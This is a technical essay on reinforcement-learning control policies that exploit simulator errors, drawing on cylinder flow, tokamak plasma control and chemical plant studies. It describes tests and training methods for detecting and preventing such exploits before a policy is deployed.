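Agreement between solvers is some evidence against an exploit, because a policy that depends on one program's quirks should not reappear in another. Rabault and colleagues trained a policy that controlled two jets on a cylinder and cut its drag by 8 per cent. In *Deep reinforcement learning for flow control exploits different physics for increasing Reynolds-number regimes*, Varela, Suárez and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this well-known test case in a different solver, Alya, with the same channel, jets and 151 pressure probes.

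At Reynolds numbers up to 1,000, the policies trained in Alya timed the jets to oppose the wake's oscillation, a strategy that engineers already knew. Jagtap describes the earlier policy similarly, as forcing locked to the phase of the vortex shedding. Alya uses a form of the flow equations that conserves energy, momentum and angular momentum on the grid, which removes one source of false dissipation.

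The agreement cannot rule out errors that both solvers share, and both simulated a two-dimensional flow. That is realistic at a Reynolds number of 100, but a cylinder's wake becomes three-dimensional at around 200, and Jagtap warns that policies trained in two dimensions may exploit orderly vortices that a real wake lacks. At 2,000, Varela and colleagues found a new strategy, a fast pulsing that energises the fluid near the surface. A policy trained at 1,000 cut the drag about as much when they applied it at 2,000, although it worked differently. Neither result is strong evidence about a real cylinder until someone repeats it in three dimensions.

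Varela and colleagues also restricted what the policy could do to the solver. To avoid unrealistically large actions, they capped each jet at about 6 per cent of the flow the cylinder intercepts, and at less than half of that for the higher Reynolds numbers. One jet always sucked in what the other blew out. The jets ramped linearly from one setting to the next, because a sudden change at the boundary could cause numerical errors. A lift penalty corrected a fault in the reward, a separate problem from the solver's errors. Without the penalty, training can settle on both jets pushing in the same direction at full strength.

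### The tokamak controller and its simulator

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds a hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Stretching the plasma vertically improves its insulation but makes it unstable, so a controller has to correct its position thousands of times a second. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies in simulation to do this on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. Every 0.1 milliseconds, each policy read the magnetic sensors and coil currents and set the voltages of 19 coils.

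The simulator, FGE, combines two sets of equations. Circuit equations give the currents in the coils and the metal vessel, including the currents that each conductor induces in the others. The plasma obeys a force balance,

J × B = ∇p

where J is the current density, B the magnetic field and ∇p the pressure gradient. FGE does not calculate how heat and current spread through the plasma. It describes the profiles of pressure and current with polynomials, and someone has to supply two of their parameters: the plasma's pressure relative to the magnetic pressure, and the safety factor at its centre. The safety factor is the number of times a magnetic field line travels round the ring the long way for each turn the short way.

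Since nobody knows these values in advance, Degrave and colleagues used domain randomisation, varying them and the plasma's electrical resistance within ranges based on past experiments. The values stayed fixed during each episode, and the policy did not receive them as inputs. The simulation also included sensor noise, delays and a random offset in the power supplies.

FGE took five time steps per action. Training discarded the data from the steps in between, but the program still used them to check whether the episode should end. A violation between two actions therefore could not go undetected, as it could in a plant simulator that checks pressure only every few seconds.

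### Learned-region avoidance

Degrave and colleagues knew that the simulator represented the dynamics poorly in some regions. They used rewards and termination conditions to keep the policy out of those regions instead of trying to correct all of them. They call this technique learned-region avoidance.

Their clearest example concerns the power supplies, which can stick at zero for an extended period when a coil's current changes direction and the controller commands too little voltage. The team added a reward term that penalised currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage when a current had to change sign, so that it crossed this region quickly. The simulator had left out this hardware behaviour, which is ordinary model mismatch, but the same technique would work for a numerical artifact in a known place.

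Termination conditions are the stricter safeguard. Felici (2022), in *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists three examples from the project: a current exceeds its limit, the plasma strays too far from its target, or the solver does not converge. The conditions also covered operating limits such as the safety factor at the plasma's edge. A termination brought a large negative reward. Every ordinary step earned between 0 and 1 before scaling, so a policy that crashed the solver also lost all later rewards. The policy therefore had no incentive to crash the solver, as it can when a penalty is badly sized.

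Degrave and colleagues call the poorly modelled regions known and describe the remedy, but do not explain how they discovered them. There is a hint in a later talk, *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where Tracey (2023) reports that deployment "mostly just worked", but that the team had to upgrade the simulator to obtain a successful policy and revise the reward to achieve stability. The team probably learned about the regions partly from failed attempts and largely from plasma physicists who knew the code.

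### Results on TCV

The policies ran on the machine without further training. In the first demonstration, the policy took control of a plasma, raised its current, stretched it, moved it 10 cm and changed its shape so that its boundary no longer touched the wall. It then returned the plasma to its starting condition and ramped the current down. Degrave and colleagues had considered it reasonable to allow errors of up to 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm.

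| Demonstration on TCV | Plasma current error (kA) | Shape error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of basic manoeuvres | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Strongly stretched plasma | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Shape proposed for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Negative triangularity (a reversed D shape) | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Snowflake (exhaust spread over several points) | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds.

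These are root-mean-square errors. The shape figures depend on a boundary that nobody can measure directly, so a program reconstructs it from the magnetic sensors, using the same force-balance equation as the simulator. An error in that equation could affect both the reconstruction and the simulator. Camera images provide a separate check, and the reconstructed boundary typically matches them to about 1 cm, so the 0.75 cm error in the first row is smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

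A policy whose reward came mainly from an artifact would have failed these tests. Degrave and colleagues did not measure how much learned-region avoidance contributed to the transfer, so the policies might have passed without it.

### Better in the simulator, worse on the machine

In the follow-up study, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) wanted more precise policies and faster training. They loosened the tolerance of FGE's solver from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, which made training two to three times faster. They report that this did not significantly affect the simulated outcome.

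The researchers then trained one policy with a stricter reward for shape and compared it with two others on the simple task of holding a plasma still for one second.

| Policy | Shape error in simulation (cm) | Shape error on TCV (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 0.688 | 1.209 |
| Updated training | 0.350 | 0.698 |
| Updated training with stricter reward | 0.178 | 0.863 |

The updated training reduced both the simulated and the real error. The stricter reward then halved the simulated error but increased the real one. The simulator underestimated the real error by 0.35 cm for the second policy and by 0.69 cm for the third, as one would expect when training selects for the simulator's score.

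This does not mean that the third policy exploited the solver. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance during that shot lay near the edge of the range used in training, and that the stricter policy coped less well with it. The error did start low and grow during the shot. The table also gives only one shot per policy, so chance may have contributed. Replaying the policy in FGE at the old tolerance would show whether any of its extra precision came from the looser solver.

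Results were similar on a harder task, controlling a snowflake plasma. With the stricter reward, the error in placing the snowflake's two X-points, where the magnetic field in the cross-section vanishes, fell from 3.46 to 0.27 cm in simulation but only from 3.66 to 1.74 cm on TCV. The plasma then began to oscillate vertically, and the policy lost control of it 0.58 seconds after taking over.

Tracey and colleagues also looked for an exploit that their own training method might have created. To save time, they split long episodes into shorter chunks, each starting from a freshly calculated plasma. The coil currents reset at the start of each chunk, so a policy could have learned to ramp them at an unsustainable rate, because the chunk would end before they reached their limit. They saw no sign of this in simulation or in a test on TCV. Part of the training still used full-length episodes,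 in which the currents did not reset.

Random exploration gave FGE's iterative solver worse starting guesses, as it does with flash calculations, and led to plasmas at the limits of physical plausibility. FGE therefore ran more slowly during training than in ordinary use, taking about two seconds for a typical step.

Tracey and colleagues gave the policy a running average of the current error as an extra input, rather than a memory of its own, because a network with memory is more likely to fit the simulator's particular dynamics.

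### Later tests on real tokamaks

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) repeated the transfer on a larger machine in San Diego in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*. They used another simulator, NSFsim, which adds a one-dimensional model of how heat and particles move through the plasma. They varied the starting temperatures, impurity level and coil currents, added sensor noise, and ended an episode when the shape was more than 16 cm from its target. The policies worked from the first shot without tuning.

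The first group of policies trained in a simulation that left out external heating to save computing time, so the plasma cooled during every episode. As a result, when heating beams kept the pressure up on DIII-D, the policies' errors in shape and position grew with the pressure. In one shot the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall. For the second group, the team held the temperature and density profiles constant within each episode and scaled them at random between episodes. These policies performed equally well at all the pressures tested, and one of them had a mean shape error below 1.2 cm in most shots.

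The missing heat did not earn the policies any false reward, so this was a mismatch rather than an exploit. Still, it shows that a hardware test can reveal conditions that training did not cover. Even in the second group, the vertical position of the X-point was typically off by 4 cm. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the remaining error mostly to differences between the simulated and the real plasma.

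Another approach is to learn the simulator from the machine's own records. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025) fitted a model with some built-in physics to 311 shots, only five of them in the high-performance regime of interest. It then used reinforcement learning to design plasma shutdowns that stayed clear of several instability limits across the model's uncertainties. In experiments on TCV, less current and energy remained when the plasma ended, a statistically significant improvement. The policy planned a trajectory in advance and did not react to measurements during the shot.

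### The 2026 simulations

*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained for the start-up of EAST, a tokamak in China, and tested only in simulation. The policy has to raise the current and density of a small plasma touching the wall, then detach it from the wall. In 1,024 test scenarios, it detached the plasma in 86 per cent and kept it detached to the end in 58 per cent.

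The termination rules are far more detailed than those for DIII-D.

| Study | Tested on | Conditions that ended a training episode |
|---|---|---|
| Degrave and colleagues | TCV | Current or safety-factor limit exceeded, plasma too far from target, solver not converged |
| Subbotin and colleagues | DIII-D | Shape more than 16 cm from target |
| Adishchev and colleagues | Simulation only | No equilibrium, plasma current below 20 kA or more than 50 kA off target, minor radius below 20 cm, edge safety factor below 2, boundary more than 20 cm off target, coil currents too far apart, and further rules once the plasma has detached |

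*Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a slower policy that regulates the plasma's stored energy and edge safety factor. Every half second, the policy can raise or lower the settings for plasma current, heating power and elongation by a limited amount, within each actuator's range. Such limits keep a policy from changing the solver's inputs abruptly, as ramping the jets does for the cylinder, but the policy can still drift slowly into a region where the model is wrong.

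### Regions that nobody has identified

All these barriers depend on someone knowing where to put them. An MIT project page, *ML-Driven Trajectory Design and Active Disruption Avoidance*, describes a policy that steers around "user-specified" danger zones, and the regions in learned-region avoidance are user-specified too. Neither method restricts training outside the listed regions, and closing one off may even lead the policy to exploit the error with the next-highest reward.

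The EAST simulations contain a possible example. Adishchev and colleagues ended episodes if the safety factor at the plasma's edge fell below 2, but it stayed above 5 in the three episodes they show in detail. At the centre, the safety factor settled at 0.5 to 0.6. In a real tokamak, a central value below 1 usually sets off sawteeth, a repeating instability that flattens the middle of the plasma and pushes the value back up towards 1. Values as low as 0.5 therefore suggest that the simulation had entered a state that a real tokamak would not sustain, and no termination rule covered it. It is unknown whether the policy gained any reward from this. Repeating the episodes with a model of sawteeth would show whether the policy still tracks its targets.

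A barrier can also fail in a region that someone has identified, because the simulator calculates the quantity the rule checks. If an artifact makes the simulated edge safety factor too high, the episode continues when it should end. Range limits on a plant policy have the same weakness when they rely on a simulated temperature or purity.

The MIT project trains its policy on several simulators with different physics at once. A policy can still exploit errors that all of them share, but tokamak researchers can test for this in short experiments. A shot on TCV lasts a second or two, and losing the plasma usually ruins only that shot. Degrave and colleagues warn that their policies are not guaranteed to prevent such losses, and they recommend a fallback controller or interlock for machines that cannot tolerate them.

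## Checks before a policy reaches the plant

A failed trial on a distillation column has worse consequences than a lost tokamak shot. The column can take hours to settle, and the trial may leave a tank of unsaleable methanol. Plant engineers therefore have more reason to look for exploits before transferring a policy to the plant. Several tests can help, but each misses some artifacts. No published study appears to have put one plant policy through all of them, so the example below is hypothetical.

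Suppose the methanol column uses 1,000 gigajoules (GJ) of steam heat a day under its existing controllers. In the simulator, a trained policy makes the same products with 960 GJ, a saving of 4 per cent. Every test has to include the existing controllers as well as the policy, because an error that favours both equally does not explain the saving.

### Mass and energy balances

The cheapest test recomputes the column's balances in a separate program, from a log of flows, temperatures and heat duties:

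unexplained energy = energy out + increase in stored energy − energy in

Suppose the heat discrepancy is 35 GJ a day with the policy and 5 GJ with the existing controllers. The 30 GJ difference is three-quarters of the claimed saving, even though 35 GJ is less than 4 per cent of the steam and might seem tolerable on its own. At €12 per GJ, €360 of the claimed €480 daily saving may come from heat that the simulator created in error.

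Each component needs its own mass balance. If 500 kg of water disappears during the day and 500 kg of methanol appears, the total mass still adds up, but the policy has gained €200 at a methanol price of €0.40 per kg.

The program that checks the energy balance must include changes in stored energy, since a policy can cut one day's steam bill by letting the column cool. It also needs the heater duty from every integration step, or it may repeat the simulator's own sampling error. If it uses the simulator's enthalpies, it can only detect errors in how the simulator adds up energy. Using measured values, such as those in steam tables, lets it also detect heat capacities that are wrong outside their fitted range.

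Checking the balances requires only one logged run of each controller. This check does not detect errors that leave the balances intact, including the false damping that makes an unstable reactor look stable.

### Smaller steps and tighter tolerances

The next test repeats both runs with the time step halved, and then halved again. With a first-order method such as Euler's, the error in the saving is roughly proportional to the step h, once h is small enough:

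G(h) = G₀ + ch

Here G(h) is the simulated saving, G₀ is the saving with perfect integration, and c is a constant. Two runs are enough to eliminate c:

G₀ = 2G(h/2) − G(h)

| Time step (seconds) | Saving in case A (%) | Saving in case B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 0.125 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Estimate for a step of zero | 0 | 3 |

In case A, the whole saving comes from integration error. In case B, integration error accounts for a quarter of the original saving, and a saving of 3 per cent remains. The third run tests the formula's assumption that halving the step halves the error. If the assumption holds, each change in the saving should be half the previous one. Savings of 4, 3.9 and 1 per cent would fail this test, which would mean the steps were still too long for a reliable estimate. With a fourth-order method, halving the step reduces the error 16-fold, so the formula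 becomes G₀ = (16G(h/2) − G(h))/15.

The three runs together take seven times as much computing as the first one alone, which is little compared with training.

A result that stays the same as the step shrinks, such as 4, 4 and 4, can still hide an exploit. The policy in the earlier heater example acts once per step, so the meter misses half of its heat at every step length. To expose this, the engineer has to hold each action for the same number of seconds while shortening the step. The engineer should also use recorded disturbances, because changing the step length in the original Tennessee Eastman model also changes the random disturbances.

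The engineer needs to test tolerances in separate runs to tell which change mattered. If a flash calculation stops at its iteration limit, a stricter tolerance alone gives the same unconverged answer, so the engineer also has to raise the limit.

### Why a wrong K-value passes both tests

The equal mixture from the section on flash calculations has true K-values of 2 and 0.5. Suppose the property package returns 2.2 for the light component.

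| | True K-values | Package's K-values |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the mixture that is vapour (%) | 50.0 | 58.3 |
| Light component in the vapour (mol per 100 mol of mixture) | 33.3 | 37.7 |
| Light component in the liquid (mol per 100 mol of mixture) | 16.7 | 12.3 |
| Total light component (mol per 100 mol of mixture) | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The simulated vapour contains 13 per cent more of the light component than it should, yet the material balance closes exactly. It would close with any K-values, because the simulator derives both compositions from that balance. The energy balance also closes, because the simulator calculates the heat for the same vapour fraction that it reports, 58.3 per cent.

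At half or a quarter of the time step, the package still returns 2.2 and the policy still gains 4.4 mol per 100 mol, so the gain looks like a real improvement.

### Warnings and out-of-range property calls

The simulator can log every solver warning, failed flash and property call outside a fitted range, together with the reward for the same interval. Suppose 173 of the 8,640 five-minute intervals in a 30-day run, or 2 per cent, have log entries, and these intervals account for 60 per cent of the policy's advantage over the existing controllers. This is suspicious but does not prove that the policy is exploiting errors, because the most profitable conditions may also be the hardest to solve. Recalculating the 173 intervals with a more robust flash would show whether the advantage was real.

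The reward may also arrive long after the error. If false vapour condenses into a product tank, the policy may earn nothing until the plant sells the product hours later. Crediting the product as it enters the tank keeps the reward close in time to the error. A policy that always holds the column outside a fitted range has a log entry in every interval, which leaves no intervals without entries for comparison. Comparing the policy with the existing controllers, which may have no entries at all, reveals this problem.

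Logging takes little computing, but someone has to find the fitted ranges, which the package may not store, and make the simulator report its property calls. The log misses silent errors, such as a wrong root of a cubic equation of state. It can also miss a mixture whose temperature and pressure are in range but whose properties nobody has measured at that composition.

### A second property package or simulator

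SimuGuard replays robot episodes with one physics setting changed, and an engineer can do the same with a column by changing only the property package. The recorded actions are fixed, so small differences add up during a replay. If outflow exceeds inflow by 1 per cent, a reflux drum that holds ten minutes' worth of liquid runs dry within 17 hours. The level controllers should therefore stay active during the replay, and the first few hours are the most informative.

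The policy then runs in closed loop with the second package, choosing its actions from the new measurements. If the saving disappears in the replay but returns in closed loop, the policy is running the column in a different way, and this new operation needs the same tests. If the saving disappears in both, either it depended on an error in the first package or the second package is wrong. Measured vapour-liquid data at the temperature and pressure where the packages differ can show which.

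Running the policy in a second simulator also changes the integrator, the update order and the flash algorithm. This can expose more errors, but the engineer then has to work out which change mattered. This test also takes the most work, because the engineer has to rebuild the column model.

Two simulators may disagree for reasons unrelated to the policy. Takács, Dudley and Snowling discuss a 2006 comparison by Sedran and colleagues, in which three commercial wastewater simulators gave significantly different reactor volumes for the same ammonia target. Takács and colleagues aim to show that such models can give consistent results, but they acknowledge differences between the packages as delivered. A fair check therefore compares how much the policy saves over the existing controllers in each simulator. Agreement is weak evidence if both simulators took their constants from the same handbook.

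### An engineer's explanation

The final test is to ask a process engineer where the policy's saving comes from. A useful explanation leads to a prediction that someone can check. For example, if the policy supposedly saves steam by lowering the reflux on cold nights, the saving should vanish in a run with constant weather.

This test can catch a wrong K-value without a second package. In the earlier example of a 50-stage column, the policy raised the pressure because the package returned a higher relative volatility at higher pressure. For most mixtures, relative volatility falls as pressure rises, so an engineer would ask why the separation had become easier.

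The test requires time from someone who knows the column, and it can miss a false gain that has a sound explanation. In the unstable reactor, for example, a higher temperature does convert more of the feed, but the simulator gets the reactor's stability wrong, and the explanation doesn't cover stability.

| Test | Errors from time steps and update order | Failed flash calculations | Property formulas outside their range |
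|---|---|---|---|
| Separate balances | Finds created or lost mass and energy, misses false damping | Finds discarded heat, misses reused K-values | Finds wrong enthalpies if it uses measured ones, misses wrong K-values |
| Smaller steps and tighter tolerances | Finds most | Finds unfinished results, may miss fallbacks | Misses them |
| Log of warnings and ranges | Misses most | Finds failures that the program reports | Finds calls outside known ranges |
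| Second property package | Misses most | Finds some, if the new package lets the flash converge | Finds them unless both packages share the error |
| Second simulator | Finds them unless it uses similar methods and steps | Finds them unless it has a similar fallback | Finds them unless it uses the same formulas and constants |
| Engineer's explanation | Finds switching with no physical purpose | Finds pressure swings with no physical purpose | Finds trends that contradict known chemistry |

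### A precedent from wastewater treatment

Wastewater engineers have already got several simulators to produce matching results for one model plant. *The COST Simulation Benchmark* (Copp) describes a model treatment plant for comparing control strategies, and *Benchmark Simulation Model no. 1 (BSM1)* (Alex, Benedetti and colleagues, 2008) gives a later version. Bacteria remove organic matter and nitrogen in five tanks, and the sludge then sinks in a settling tank that the model divides into ten layers. The benchmark fixes the equations, parameters and inflows, so any difference in the results of an uncontrolled run comes from the software or from how someone used it.

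Copp reports that the developers verified the results with seven simulation packages and a separate FORTRAN program. Each simulator needed its own alterations and fine-tuning before the results agreed, although all were supposed to solve the same model. An initial disagreement between two simulators is therefore weak evidence against a policy.

Alex and colleagues publish reference results so that new users can check their own version of the simulator. The user simulates 100 days with a constant inflow and compares the final state with the published one. The user also compares results at 15-minute intervals over the first day of a varying inflow. These runs keep the aeration and recycle flows fixed, so errors in the controller code cannot affect the comparison.

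The published figures also allow a balance check by hand. The model includes inert particles that no process creates or destroys.

| Stream | Flow (m³ per day) | Inert particles (g/m³) | Inert particles (kg per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming wastewater | 18,446 | 51.2 | 944.4 |
| Treated water | 18,061 | 4.39 | 79.3 |
| Waste sludge | 385 | 2,247 | 865.1 |

The two outgoing streams total 944.4 kg, equal to the inflow. This balance would still close if the growth rate of the ammonia-removing bacteria were wrong, even though the simulated treated water would then contain the wrong amount of ammonia.

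Agreement between the simulators has the same limit because they all use one biological model, with parameters for about 15 °C. Comparing them tests the programming and the numerical solution but not the biology. Swapping the property package in a single simulator tests the property formulas, while the integrator stays the same.

The benchmark also includes safeguards against unrealistic control. Alex and colleagues require measurement noise and realistic delays, and for this reason they gave even the fastest sensors a one-minute response time. The score for sludge production adds any increase in the solids stored in the plant to the sludge removed, so a controller cannot improve its score by leaving sludge in the tanks.

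A trained policy might still exploit the scoring, which uses values sampled every 15 minutes. A policy that acts every minute could switch off the air supply to one tank only when the values are sampled. The tank would get air for 14 of every 15 minutes, but the score would include no aeration energy for it. This exploit is hypothetical, and a blower that responds slowly enough would make it less effective. Adding up the energy at every integration step would remove it.

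### What published studies disclose

Studies of trained plant policies report far less about numerical settings than the wastewater benchmark does. Researchers may have checked these settings without reporting it, but readers cannot judge the results without that information.

*PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of training environments that includes a stirred reactor, an extraction column, a crystalliser and four connected water tanks. The paper names the two libraries that can do the integration, CasADi and JAX, but gives no tolerances, counts of solver failures or results with smaller steps. The settings are in the public code.

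One check compares the policies with an "oracle", a controller that plans ahead using the environment's own equations and exact knowledge of the coming disturbances. The oracle shares any mistake in the equations, so the comparison cannot reveal a wrong property formula. It might reveal a policy that exploits integration errors, because the oracle solves the equations with its own numerical method. A policy that beat the oracle would be suspect. In the main comparison of three learning methods on four problems, every policy scored below the oracle. This is some evidence against a large exploit, but a policy could benefit from a small one and still score below the oracle because of other weaknesses.

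*Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2019) describes a policy trained on a simulator of a vinyl acetate plant. When the pressure of the ethylene feed rose to 120 per cent of normal, the policy adjusted the target of a pressure controller once a minute. It restored the vaporiser's pressure within a few minutes, while under the standard controller alone the pressure had not settled after 30 minutes. The comparison took place in the training simulator, and the paper gives no details of the solver, tolerances or failures.

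The system is also meant to explain its procedures to operators, who would then decide whether to use them. A planning program that reasons from the plant's manuals was supposed to produce the explanations, but the researchers still did that part by hand. Such an explanation could help an engineer judge which valve to move, but it would not test whether the simulator got the size of the effect right, because the planner's rules contain no numbers, only statements such as "if the pressure rises, the controller closes the valve".

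Zhu, Rendall and colleagues made a stronger comparison in *Control of A Polyol Process Using Reinforcement Learning*, a study with the chemical company Dow. They trained a policy to control the temperature and the feed rates of two reactants in a simulated batch reactor that makes polyols, with a higher reward for reaching the product specification sooner. Within the original limits, the policy's feed rates closely matched both a published optimal recipe and historical records from the plant.

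Zhu and colleagues then raised the upper limits on all three variables, and the policy shortened the batch by 18 per cent. They attribute the gain to faster feeding, with pauses for the reactants to be used up, and say this fits their prior knowledge. An engineer should give this kind of explanation, but the match with the plant records was for the old limits, and the gain appeared only above them. Faster feeding also releases heat faster, so an error in the simulated cooling or reaction rate could matter more. The paper gives no solver settings and reports no rerun of the faster batch in another simulator.

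*A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Simultaneous Generation, Design and Control*, by Reynoso-Donzelli and Ricardez-Sandoval, discloses more about failures. Their agent chose reactors, separators and controller settings, using neural networks trained on the results of detailed simulations. One group of networks predicted whether a design would break a limit, let a stream run dry or violate the simulator's equations, and the agent was penalized for any of these.

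The best designs were then rerun in the detailed models. The reactors stayed below their 8-litre limit, though one peaked at about 7.9 litres. This rerun tests for errors in the neural networks but cannot reveal errors in the detailed models, which supplied the training data. Those models assume a constant relative volatility of 2.5, so the agent could not exploit a volatility that drifted outside its fitted range.

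| Study | Integration software | Tolerances | Solver failures | Comparison beyond the training environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloor and colleagues (*PC-Gym*) | CasADi or JAX | Not stated | Not stated | Controller using the same equations |
| Kubosawa and colleagues (2019) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Zhu and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Published recipe and plant records, within the original limits |
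| Reynoso-Donzelli and Ricardez-Sandoval | Not stated | Not stated | Penalised | Best designs rerun in the detailed models |

Fusion researchers have been more open about their solvers than plant researchers have. Tracey and colleagues reported their solver tolerances, and the 2026 study of the EAST tokamak described how training handled a failed equilibrium calculation. Plant researchers could report the same information in a few sentences.

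### Prevention during training

Engineers can also make exploits less rewarding during training by varying the time step, update order, flash settings and property package between episodes. This works only if an exploit loses enough reward when the simulator error it relies on is absent. Suppose a behaviour gains 5 units of reward under one of four settings and loses 1 unit under each of the others. Its average gain is (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5 units, so training still favours it. Scoring each policy by its worst result across the four settings would remove the incentive.

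Varying the settings may not stop a policy with memory from using an exploit. The policy could learn to recognise the current setting from early measurements and use the exploit only when it increases the reward. Zhu and colleagues gave their policy a memory because a batch depends on its history.

The main objection, which also applies to domain randomisation, is that errors common to all the settings remain, such as faulty data behind all four property packages. Further training on the plant can correct such an error, because the plant does not share it. In their 2025 survey, Bloor and colleagues describe work by Petsagkourakis and colleagues that follows this pattern for bioprocesses, with long training on an approximate model and then a shorter adaptation to the true process. The first plant trials still carry the risk that the simulator was meant to avoid.

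Limiting how fast a policy can change the inputs works against exploits that need rapid switching or abrupt pressure changes, but not against a slow drift into a region where the simulator is wrong. In the four main *PC-Gym* problems, the penalty for changing the inputs was zero, even for abrupt changes.

A separate *PC-Gym* test shows that aggressive control can backfire outside the training range. Two policies trained on a reactor whose inlet temperature jumped to random values between 330 and 370 K. Within that range, the more aggressive policy fell short of the oracle by an average of 77, against 139 for the more cautious one. At 375 K, the aggressive policy overreacted and caused a spike in the reactor temperature, and its shortfall was 525 against 408. The test had only one trained policy of each type, so it does not show how common the problem is.

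Slow actions are a disadvantage when a quick response is useful. If a valve may move by only 1 percentage point a minute, a 30-point correction takes half an hour. The vinyl acetate policy restored the pressure in a few minutes, and a similar limit on its pressure target might have removed most of the benefit.

A penalty for leaving the fitted ranges acts on property errors directly. Bloor and colleagues subtract a term from the reward r that grows with the size of the violation:

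r − λ × (amount by which the state exceeds its limits)

In tests on a reactor that had to stay between 321 and 327 K, the measured rate of violations fell from 7.3 to 0.03 per cent. The same term could keep a column within the range of its vapour-pressure data, just as the tokamak researchers kept their policy out of regions they knew to be poorly modelled.

The size of λ matters because the policy can still gain by leaving the range if the false reward there exceeds the penalty. If λ is 1 unit per degree and a false reward of 5 units begins 2 degrees outside the range, the policy incurs a penalty of 2 units and gains a net 3. A larger λ prevents this, but it also keeps the policy away from any real profit outside the range.

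Tight limits can also exclude real improvements, possibly including the faster polyol batch. Instead of rejecting a promising result outside the range, engineers could measure the missing properties, refit the formulas and train again. On the plant, they could raise the feed limit a little at a time and compare each batch with the simulator's prediction before raising it further.
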